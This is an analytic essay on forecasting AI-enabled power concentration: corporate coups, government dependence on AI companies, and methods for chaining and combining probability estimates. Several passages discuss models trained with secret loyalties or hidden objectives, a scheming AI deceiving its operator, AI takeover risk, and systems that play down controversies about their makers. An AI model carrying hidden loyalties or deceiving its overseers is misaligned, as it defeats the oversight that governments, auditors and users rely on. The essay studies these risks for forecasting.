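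**Someone has to choose to plant a secret loyalty.** An executive who did so would risk exposure for years, since a later test could reveal what an old model had been trained to do. The executive also couldn't tell most of the staff. Davidson expects that if a company asked all its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the story would soon become public.

**Military systems are numerous and built separately.** Davidson expects different weapons to use specialised systems, perhaps hundreds of them, that interact in complicated ways. The AI model that a company sells to the public won't directly control every drone. The company's AI might help to design these systems, but he doesn't know whether it could put them all under one small group's control, and thinks that might be really hard.

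Militaries inspect what they buy, and contractors might have people, or less powerful AI, check the designs for obvious flaws. Armed forces already worry that Chinese spies could be working inside AI companies, so they have a reason to look for tampering even if they trust the chief executive.

The protection that inspection gives depends on whether anybody can detect a secret loyalty. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors may be able to find more sophisticated ones by testing a model in many situations, studying its internal workings or searching its training data. But a company might not give auditors enough access, and if its AI is far ahead of everybody else's, outsiders may lack the tools to examine it. 80,000 Hours thinks secret loyalties could turn out to be easy to defend against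 but "wouldn't bet on it".

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argued that an executive who had made a system deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving the executive too. Someone 95% sure of its loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of handing power to a misaligned AI, and the head of an AI company has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson wasn't convinced, because he expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide goals of their own. A company could put a huge research effort into creating secret loyalties, while a scheming AI would have to work out by itself how to pass every test. A company that was about to release the model anyway would also have accepted much of the risk already.

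Filan replied that a plotter would need to spread the AI further and faster than an honest company would, especially into the armed forces, and Davidson accepted this. An executive who takes misalignment seriously is therefore less likely to attempt a coup, so a forecaster who thinks AI companies are careless about misalignment should give a higher probability that one of their leaders will try.

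Competition between companies also lowers this risk. Davidson thinks two separate companies would provide much of the protection, because their systems could audit each other, and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot that the other company's AI controls. This works only if the systems are independent, and the protection would end if the companies merged.

### When a government stops constraining a company

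A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve its citizens. Elections might continue, but 80,000 Hours warns that economic and technological change could be too fast for a vote every few years to have much effect. Companies could also lobby each member of the US Congress, offering money and superhuman AI help for re-election campaigns. Governments would then mostly serve the interests of huge AI companies.

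The US government is still a long way from depending on AI companies for tax revenue. It collects roughly $5 trillion a year. To supply half of that at the current 21% corporate tax rate, AI companies would need annual profits of about $12 trillion, well over a third of US economic output. Their share of tax revenue could rise much sooner if automation eliminated the wages the government now taxes. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and AI might eventually earn a similar share.

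A company doesn't necessarily gain power over a government that depends on its taxes. A state that depends on oil revenue may own the oil company, or be able to nationalise it. A government could likewise seize an AI company's data centres, so the company's power depends largely on whether the government could keep them running without its cooperation. If the AI systems obeyed only the company, or the company could move its work abroad quickly, it could credibly threaten to withdraw. Otherwise the government would probably have more bargaining power.

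A company can make a government dependent on its infrastructure without such large profits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that these firms are using AI to increase their power whether or not the technology works well. They already own the computing infrastructure and data that AI companies need, and they seek government subsidies and steady public contracts. The institute also argues that the industry uses the race with China to avoid regulation.

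On this account, the company most likely to gain the powers of a state may not be the one with the best model. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners that include Amazon and Google. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own only about 10% of the company. Shares can carry different voting rights, so this doesn't settle who controls Anthropic, but its suppliers and investors clearly have some leverage over it. A forecaster who considers only AI developers could miss a government's dependence on the cloud companies that supply them.

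AI Now also describes the industry's power as "vastly inflated" and contingent. In 2025 it called the boom a bubble and saw no profitable uses of AI, now or on the horizon. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. This weakens the claim that AI companies lack customers, although revenue isn't profit and investors still doubt that the spending on data centres will pay off.

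AI Now's other reason for thinking corporate power can be reversed has held up better. It points out that the US government proved in court that Google maintains an illegal monopoly in search. A government that can still win such a case against one of the world's largest companies doesn't depend on that company in the sense used here.

Biased advice could make officials dependent without their knowledge. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. This is a very mild form of loyalty, and some developers say they don't want it. Finke and Casper quote Anthropic's published principles for its AI model Claude, under which Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. If officials asked AI systems how to regulate the systems' makers, even a small bias in every answer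 could matter.

### How far a company would have to grow

A company could also escape control by becoming richer than everybody else, as a country might, but it would start much smaller. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours puts at 0.6% of world output. Even that share overstates Walmart's size, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while output counts only the value each business adds.

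Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's after *t* years is (1/99) × (1.30/1.03)^*t*, which reaches 1 after about 20 years, when the company produces half of world output. A country that started with 25% would reach half in about 5 years at the same growth rates.

AI companies' revenues are much less than 1% of world output. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Four quarters at Anthropic's level would total $68 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. At 30% annual growth, a company of that size would need about 32 years to reach half of world output.

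But AI companies have been growing much faster than 30% a year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to show how unusual the growth is, not as a reasonable forecast. Either the growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the whole economy.

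The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, although 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. Forecasters should also be wary of early reports. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected an earlier figure of about $70 billion to $50 billion.

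Kokotajlo thinks one company could outgrow the rest of the world even without its government's help. In his scenario, only that company has superintelligent AI. It sells profitable products to everybody else and spends the money on raw materials and labour, which it uses to build robots and factories that can make more of themselves. It keeps its best AI and industrial technology for itself. Once the robot economy is large enough, the company no longer needs customers, and the money it earned from them becomes almost worthless.

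For this to work, the company must be the only one with superintelligence until it owns more than half of the world's useful machinery. Kokotajlo thinks that could happen within months if robots multiply fast enough. Davidson's doubts about how fast robots would multiply and whether suppliers would cooperate apply here too, and he adds that governments could tax whatever the company did in their territory. Unlike a country, a company also needs its home government to leave it alone throughout, and a government that noticed could send in the police. Kokotajlo's claim is much more plausible if the company has already captured its government or hidden its plans.

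No company has recently held a lead that long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since GPT-4 lost its place in February 2024, the top position has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Companies could catch up quickly partly because their employees move between them, which Filan and Davidson both think evens out the competition.

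These figures don't rule out a longer lead. They track individual models, so one company can replace its own model at the top, and they leave out what companies keep private. At the hundredfold speedup in research that Kokotajlo imagines, a seven-week lead would equal about 13 years of progress at today's pace. Frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence against a company outgrowing the world under present conditions, but weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

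### Do chartered companies provide a reference class?

European governments used to grant charters to trading companies, some of which governed territory. The most famous, the English East India Company, was founded in 1600, won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and had a larger army than Britain's around 1800. Its history shows that a business can gain the power to collect taxes, run courts and keep an army.

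Seven other well-known companies also governed territory:

- the Dutch East India Company
- the Virginia Company
- the Hudson's Bay Company
- the Royal Niger Company
- the Imperial British East Africa Company
- the British South Africa Company
- the British North Borneo Company

None of the eight companies took over its home state. The home state ended each company's rule by revoking its charter, buying it out or absorbing its territory. With zero takeovers in eight cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 10 chance that the next such company would take over its home state.

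That 10% applies only to companies that already have territory and armed force, so it doesn't help to estimate how many companies get that far. Most never do, including most of the chartered companies that only traded. The list is also short and hand-picked, and because it includes no successes, the 10% comes mostly from the correction.

The English company's history also illustrates how a company can depend on the state. From 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year from it, a useful sum but a small part of public revenue. A few years later the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. Parliament granted one in 1773 and passed a law giving ministers more control over the company's affairs. The company had many friends in Parliament, but the government still had more bargaining power because it could refuse to rescue the company. The Crown didn't take over completely for another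 85 years, so the company was weakly supervised for a long time.

The historical rate may be too high for AI companies because chartered companies operated under different conditions. They took over distant places, often by exploiting divisions among local rulers, and their home governments allowed them to use force. An AI company trying to control the United States would face a strong state on its own soil.

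Other differences suggest that it's too low. The English company relied on Indian soldiers, and a mutiny among them in 1857 led directly to the end of its rule, whereas loyal machines wouldn't mutiny. Ministers in London could also understand a trading company's business well enough to regulate it. They might not understand an AI company's systems, or might have to ask the company for advice. A chartered company's rise also took many decades, which gave Parliament time to respond.

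The closest modern equivalent would be an AI company gaining control of a small, poor state that buys all its security and administrative systems from that company. Judging from history, this is considerably more likely than a company taking over a great power, so a forecast for any country in the world should be higher than the forecasts for the United States below.

### A chain for seizure

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2046, a company's leaders will have controlled the US armed forces for at least a year against the orders of the lawful government. The percentages are invented. The first condition is the same as in the estimate for a president who refuses to leave office, so it should have the same probability.

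| Condition, assuming all the earlier ones hold | Chance | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI and robots can do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials | 50% | Progress in robotics |
| The armed forces rely on AI from one company, or from two that could collude, and no independent system can stop it | 30% | Lower if the military buys from several companies and has them check each other |
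| Leaders of such a company try to take control | 20% | Higher if executives evade oversight by their boards; lower if they fear misalignment |
| Staff, auditors and the military fail to discover the plot in time | 40% | Results of tests in which auditors search for hidden objectives that researchers have planted |
| The hidden loyalty reaches enough separately built systems, and officials and rival companies can't regain control | 40% | Lower if weapons have off-switches that work without the AI |

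Multiplying the five gives 0.48%. This excludes the chance that a company secretly builds a force of its own, which 80,000 Hours considers possible after a large enough intelligence explosion. A forecaster might add 0.2% for that, bringing the total to about 0.7%.

This estimate is far below Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Much of the difference comes from the first two rows, which have a combined chance of 15% here, compared with about 61% for his three "fairly likely" conditions if each is put at 85%. His estimate also has no deadline, so powerful AI is more likely to arrive within the period it covers. The rest of the difference comes from the last three rows, which roughly correspond to his two doubtful steps and have a combined chance of 3.2% here, compared with 16% in his estimate.

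A long chain can also make an event look less likely than it is. Someone who would attempt a takeover only with a good chance of success is more likely to try when inspection is weak, so the probabilities in the fourth and fifth rows should be higher than for a randomly chosen company. Raising both to 60% would increase the result from 0.5% to about 1.1%.

### A chain for dependence

The event is a period of five years, completed by the end of 2046, in which the US government enforces no restriction that a particular company strongly opposes, because officials believe they can't do without the company. A company doesn't qualify if it only wins most of its lobbying battles, or if it gets its way because the government agrees with it.

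| Condition, assuming all the earlier ones hold | Chance | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI and robots can do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials | 50% | Progress in robotics |
| One company provides most of the government's AI, or most of its revenue | 25% | The company's share of government contracts and tax receipts; how long it leads its rivals |
| The government couldn't replace the company or run its systems without it | 50% | Lower if agencies keep copies of the models on their own computers and rehearse a change of supplier |
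| The company resists restrictions, and the government gives way for five years | 50% | Whether the government wins court cases and disputes over military use |

The result is 3.1%. Dependence could also happen without such powerful AI, through the infrastructure and public contracts that AI Now describes. If the chance of that is 2% in the other half of cases, it adds 1%, for a total of about 4%.

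On these figures, dependence is about six times as likely as a seizure, mainly because it doesn't require anyone to commit a crime or hide a plot. But the total depends heavily on the definition. If two years without an enforced restriction were enough to qualify, the last row might rise to 70% and the total to about 5.4%. If the company also had to be able to remove ministers, the total might fall below 1%.

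The same news can also change the two estimates by different amounts. If the Pentagon began to use two independent AI suppliers for every weapon, the estimate for seizure should fall sharply, but the estimate for dependence might hardly change, because the tax authority and economic ministries could still rely on one company. If a company's revenue kept tripling for several more years, the estimate for dependence should rise more than the estimate for seizure, because a company can buy influence over a government more easily than control of its weapons.

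## Adding the three estimates together

A forecaster who has separately estimated the chances of national dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control may also want the chance that at least one of them happens. Adding the three estimates gives too high a figure, because the outcomes can occur together. If the head of an AI company seizes the US government, that is both corporate control and a domestic takeover. If the new ruler then uses the country's lead in AI to control other governments, it is also national dominance, and the sum counts that future three times.

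The estimates also need the same deadline and compatible definitions. The worked examples for presidents and companies ended in 2046, while the one for national dominance ended in 2050. The example of a president who refuses to leave office left out takeovers by company leaders, so it can't be used to estimate how often a company coup is a domestic takeover.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to combine estimates of three events happening by 2050. D is a domestic takeover of the United States by any small group, including a company's leaders. I is international dominance by any one country. C is a company gaining the powers of the US government, either by seizing them or because the government comes to depend on it. The figures in this example are invented.

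The forecaster gives D a 10% chance, and gives I a 40% chance if D happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of I is then

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.045 = 8.5%.

The 0.04 is the chance that D and I both happen. The forecaster puts C at 6%, the overlap of D and C at 3%, the overlap of C and I at 2%, and the chance of all three at 1.5%. The combined estimate comes from the standard formula for overlapping events:

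P(at least one) = P(D) + P(I) + P(C) − P(D and I) − P(D and C) − P(C and I) + P(D and I and C)

= 10% + 8.5% + 6% − 4% − 3% − 2% + 1.5% = **17%**

The plain sum is 24.5%. It includes the futures with all three outcomes three times. Subtracting the three overlaps removes those futures three times, so the formula adds their 1.5% back once.

Splitting the 17% into cases that can't happen together makes it easier to check:

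| What happens | Chance | An example |
|---|---|---|
| D only | 4.5% | A president cancels elections, but other countries keep their independence |
| I only | 4% | China, or a democratic United States, controls other countries' trade and defence |
| C only | 2.5% | The US government can no longer refuse a company that runs its AI systems |
| D and I | 2.5% | A president takes over the United States and then dominates other countries |
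| D and C | 1.5% | A chief executive takes over the United States but can't dominate other countries |
| C and I | 0.5% | The United States dominates other countries while depending on one company, and elections continue |
| D, I and C | 1.5% | A chief executive takes over the United States and then dominates other countries |
| **At least one** | **17%** | |

The combined estimate can't be lower than the largest single estimate, here 10%, or higher than the sum of the three. None of the seven cases can have a negative probability. If the forecaster had put the overlap of C and I at 4% and the chance of all three at 0.5%, the cases in which C happens alongside at least one of the others would add up to 6.5%, which is impossible if C is 6%.

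Whether company coups count as domestic takeovers doesn't affect the total, provided that the forecaster is consistent. Suppose the 3% overlap of D and C consists entirely of company coups. Leaving them out of D would reduce it to 7%, remove its overlap with C and reduce its overlap with I to 2.5%. The total would still be 17%.

### Does a coup lead to dominance?

Davidson has said that somebody who wanted to take over the world might do best to stage an AI-enabled coup first in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. He also told Filan that the United States is unlikely to dominate the world completely without a coup, because many groups share power within it. In the example, the 40% depends on what a new ruler would do and the 5% on how well divided power restrains a country.

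There is a good argument for a figure well above 5% after a coup. Davidson points out in his Forethought essay that whoever seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and so stop the country's technology from spreading abroad. The new ruler might also want to dominate other countries. Filan remarked that people who stage coups are probably more bellicose than average, and Davidson agreed.

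Filan also raised the objection that countries generally seem to run better when power is spread out, so a dictator's economy might grow too slowly to dominate anybody. Davidson replied that a dictator could leave ordinary economic decisions to markets and put loyal AI systems at the important decision points. He called this a scary possibility but said he hadn't thought much about whether it would work.

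But a good strategy for would-be world rulers isn't evidence that most coup leaders want to rule the world. The forecaster needs the chance of dominance given a coup, which is 40% in the example. Davidson's claim about strategy bears more on the chance of a coup given dominance, which is 4 ÷ 8.5, or 47%. The two figures are close only because D and I are about equally likely in the example. If many people staged coups and few had ambitions abroad, most world rulers could have started with a coup even though very few coups led to world rule.

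The 40% should also depend on how far ahead the country is. AI capable of taking over the United States would already be extremely powerful, so if other countries were years behind, the new ruler could probably overpower them soon afterwards. That doesn't follow if China is six months behind. The 40% also depends on where the coup happens. Davidson thinks a dictator in a less powerful country might hold on to power permanently by making a deal with a stronger one, but would probably be too weak to gain much beyond its borders. A forecaster who defined D as a takeover of *any* country should therefore use much less than 40%.

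The claim that divided power protects other countries is plausible for the United States as it is now. But one of Davidson's reasons for it is competition between American AI companies, which would end if only one company was left. He allows in the Forethought essay that a single company might sell its AI abroad at monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. He also leaves open whether several American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy new technology. The United States could gain a lot of control over other countries in these ways without a coup.

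Kokotajlo's reply to Forethought's essay is another reason for an estimate above 5%. If leaks, spying and hacking become much harder during an intelligence explosion, as he expects, a country could keep its technology to itself without a dictator to enforce secrecy. However, a democratic government would still have to stop the technology from being sold.

Davidson's claim also covers only the United States. Event I includes dominance by China, whose leaders already face fewer domestic limits and wouldn't need an American coup, so part of the 5% has to cover that possibility.

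Changing the two conditional figures has very different effects on the combined estimate:

- If the 40% rises to 60%, the chance of dominance rises from 8.5% to 10.5%, but the combined estimate stays at 17%. The extra cases of dominance all follow or accompany a coup, so the forecaster has already counted them.
- If the 5% rises to 15%, the chance of dominance rises to 17.5% and the combined estimate rises to 26%, assuming that the extra cases don't involve corporate control.

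More than half of the chance of dominance, 4.5 of the 8.5 percentage points, comes from futures without a coup. Dominance is eight times as likely after a coup, but futures without one are nine times as common.

### A company that outgrows the world

Davidson's essay has an appendix on whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. That possibility complicates the overlap of C and I. To keep its monopoly on the best AI for long enough to do so, the company might buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby the government or sabotage its rivals.

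Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a competitor caught up would need to double that capital every month to overtake everybody else, since $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion. He calls the whole scenario unlikely.

The government would want to intervene, so the company would have a strong reason to make it over-reliant on the company's services. Success would therefore probably involve corporate control along the way. A forecaster has to decide whether this outcome counts as I, since a company that produces most of the world's output isn't a country, and its home country's government might have lost its independence too. If it doesn't count as I, it belongs under C, or under both D and C if the company also takes over the government.

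### Shared causes

Someone without figures for the overlaps might treat the three events as independent. The chance that none of them happened would then be 0.90 × 0.915 × 0.94, or 77.4%, so the combined estimate would be 22.6% instead of 17%. The chance of all three would be 0.10 × 0.085 × 0.06, or about 0.05%, a thirtieth of the 1.5% in the example.

The three events aren't independent because an intelligence explosion would make all of them more likely. It could give one country a long lead, one company a monopoly and one president AI that nobody else could match. Election forecasters face the same problem with polls. Suppose a candidate loses only if the polls are badly wrong in three states, each with a 20% chance of that happening. The candidate's chance of losing is 0.8% if the errors are independent, but could be close to 20% if the pollsters made the same mistake everywhere. One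 commenter on Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* thought the group's 2016 model hadn't been robust enough to shared errors, and that FiveThirtyEight's model had handled them better.

The forecaster can allow for a shared cause by splitting the example into futures with and without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the chance of one is 20%, and that the events are independent within each column:

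| | With an intelligence explosion (20%) | Without one (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 38% | 3% | 10% |
| I | 38.5% | 1% | 8.5% |
| C | 26% | 1% | 6% |
| At least one | 72% | 4.9% | 18.3% |

The single estimates are unchanged, but the overlaps are much larger than if the events were independent overall. The overlap between D and I rises from 0.85% to 3%, between D and C from 0.6% to 2%, and between C and I from 0.5% to 2%.

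The overlap of C and I now equals the forecaster's original figure, so an intelligence explosion is enough to explain it. The other two overlaps are still one percentage point below the original 4% and 3%. Direct links between the outcomes can explain these gaps, since a coup makes dominance easier and a company coup is by definition a domestic takeover.

A shared cause also changes how to read the 40% and 5%. In the table, a coup has no effect on dominance, yet the chance of dominance is about 30% if there is a coup and 6% if there isn't, because a coup is a sign that an intelligence explosion has probably happened. Anyone who treated the gap between 40% and 5% as the effect of a coup would greatly overestimate how much preventing coups would protect other countries.

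If the chance of an intelligence explosion doubled to 40%, D would rise to 17%, I to 16% and C to 11%, and the combined estimate would rise from 18.3% to about 32%.

Some links between the scenarios reduce their overlap. Filan suggested that a president planning a takeover would want to stop anyone else staging an AI-enabled coup, and Davidson agreed that this was likely if a company coup looked plausible. A president who had already succeeded could also nationalise the leading AI company. Presidential takeover and corporate control may both be more likely in an intelligence explosion, but each makes the other less likely once it has happened.

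### How long chains of steps go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of conditions can make an estimate too low even before anyone combines it with others. During the 2016 campaign, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

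Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that every candidate had to get through similar stages. If all 17 had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to about a third, but they should add up to 100% because somebody had to win. They think the main mistake was ignoring dependence, because a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the others. For example, an even chance at the first stage and a 75% chance at each later one would give an overall chance of 12%. Silver later wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016).

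The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In the passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he gives three causes. People estimate the chance of each step as it looks today, rather than assuming the earlier steps have happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anybody can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps.

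The chain for a US president who stays in office unlawfully shows how much the first of these can matter. It used a 40% chance that a president would try and a 60% chance that nobody would stop the attempt, *given* that the government had already deployed AI systems that put the president's orders above the law. Someone thinking of today's politicians and soldiers might answer 10% and 20%, which would lower the result from 1.8% to 0.15% even if they agreed with every other figure in the chain.

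Joe Carlsmith faced the same difficulty in estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which would be an AI takeover rather than one of the three outcomes here. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5% by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he warns that people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the total. He also calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. His overall estimate is now above 10%.

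Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, later estimated the probabilities of the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that their overall figure was 1%, higher than the product of their median answers, which is about 0.2%. The forecasters may not have fully assumed the earlier premises when they judged the later ones. Part of the gap could also come from using medians, because the product of a group's median answers needn't equal the median of its members' own products.

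Chains can still be useful. Yudkowsky had cited a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He admits that it's hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by breaking the process into steps, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly.

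A forecaster can test a chain by estimating the whole event directly. Carlsmith's project asked its forecasters to do this and to say whether the two answers differed. If the direct estimate is five times the product of the steps, at least one of them is wrong, and the later steps are a good place to look for the error. Adding the routes a chain leaves out can matter just as much. In the example of the president, takeovers without loyal AI or exclusive access added 2.8 percentage points to the chain's 1.8%.

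People also make errors that push an estimate up. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often fail to multiply the chances of independent events. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, which is lower than most people would guess. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many alternative routes makes their total far too high. It notes that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and are more likely to say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to assume that it's probable.

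## Collecting estimates from several people and comparing them

A forecaster who lists many routes to an outcome can raise their total estimate without noticing. Collecting estimates from other people creates a similar problem, because their answers depend partly on how the question divides up the subject.

### What happens when a question names the parts

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees* using the question of why a car might fail to start. A fault tree sorts everything that could go wrong into branches, such as problems with the battery or the fuel. The psychologists used trees with four to eight branches and varied what the trees left out, how much detail they gave and how the branches were divided.

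In *Fault Trees*, people were quite insensitive to what was missing from a fault tree. They judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, but extra detail alone made little difference.

A survey on AI could go wrong in the same ways. If it replaced corporate control with an "other" category, respondents would probably give that category too little probability. If it had separate questions on military coups and executive coups but only one on national dominance, domestic takeover would probably look more important than if it also had a single question.

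Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

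Respondents might be treating the list as a hint from the researcher. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate what share of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit was random, so it gave no hint about the answer, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is

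P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Spelling out the parts of A usually increases s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes them more vivid.

A questionnaire that lists only the bad outcomes tends to push answers up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a respondent's support is 10 for "AI concentrates power by 2050" and 90 for "it doesn't". The answer is 10/100, or 10%. If the question names national dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control, and support for concentration rises to 15, the answer becomes 15/105, or 14%. If the question instead lists ways in which power could stay dispersed, such as courts resisting a president or rivals catching up with the leading company, and support for "it doesn't" rises to 110, the answer falls to 10/120,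 or 8%. Tversky and Koehler found both effects in their experiments.

Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. Thirty-two men experienced in planning searches for lost people judged a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside.

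Naming parts can also lower the total, if all the parts named are unlikely. A respondent who finds the idea of a company coup absurd might give a lower estimate of power concentration if the question mentions one. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that when people estimate two probabilities that should add up to 100%, the estimates sometimes add up to more and sometimes to less.

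A single question about power concentration may produce too low an estimate because people forget some of the routes to it, while separate questions about each route may produce estimates that add up to too much. Tversky and Koehler found that this excess grows when the same evidence fits several possibilities. Estimates about AI are prone to this because signs of an intelligence explosion would support national dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control, and a respondent could count the same signs fully toward each.

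Adding up someone's separate estimates double-counts any overlap between the outcomes, so the fair comparison is between their single answer and a combined estimate that corrects for overlap. If someone answers 12% to the single question and their separate answers combine to 17%, overlap doesn't explain the difference of 5 percentage points. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth, but the difference is a useful indication of how much the wording matters.

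### What expert surveys have asked

Some surveys combine the three outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives figures for one item that covers both power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits. In late 2025, its experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm from this by 2030 at 18% if governments and organisations took no new measures, and at 11% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% average is 12.1% to 24.8%, but individual experts may have given figures well outside that range, because the interval only describes uncertainty about the panel's average.

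An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as authoritarian lock-in. Both a monopoly that overcharged the world by a little over $100 billion and a permanent global dictatorship would qualify, so the 18% is not the probability of either. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also warn against adding up the estimates for the study's 24 risks, because they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one would cause a catastrophe.

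Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Six raised a worry about power concentration, which Field et al. describe as a "company, nation, or group" using automated research to move ahead faster than anyone else can catch up. The interviews were open-ended, so the other 19 may share the worry without having mentioned it. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. That would raise the risk of corporate control or domestic takeover, depending on who had access.

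AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and covered authoritarian control and inequality separately. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 73% of respondents expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about authoritarian misuse of AI, and 71% about economic inequality. These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome they think has a 2% chance.

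AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest edition of the survey, from 2024. A change of a few percentage points from the 2023 figures may reflect differences in who replied.

Surveys of specialists in AI safety and governance are rarer. AI Impacts' *Surveys of experts on levels of AI Risk* (2023) lists two, compared with six surveys of AI experts in general. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked such specialists about several scenarios for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, including war and deliberate misuse. They asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened and say which scenario was responsible. The answers show how respondents ranked the scenarios but not how likely they thought any of them was. "Misuse" could also mean misuse by a dictator or by a terrorist.

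The most useful figures for domestic takeover come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be "authoritarian" on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. China and Russia are now, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight countries would join them, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

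Those two figures allow a rough calculation of the risk for each country. If the eight democracies had equal and independent risks, each would need a risk of about 12% for the chance of two or more falling to be 25%. The chance of three or more falling would then be about 6%, close to the panel's 5%, and the chance of at least one falling would be 64%. The risks are probably correlated, which would allow a lower average, but the average would be about 7% even if no democracy ever fell alone. The group includes countries as different as the United States, India and Germany, so the average isn't an estimate for any one of them.

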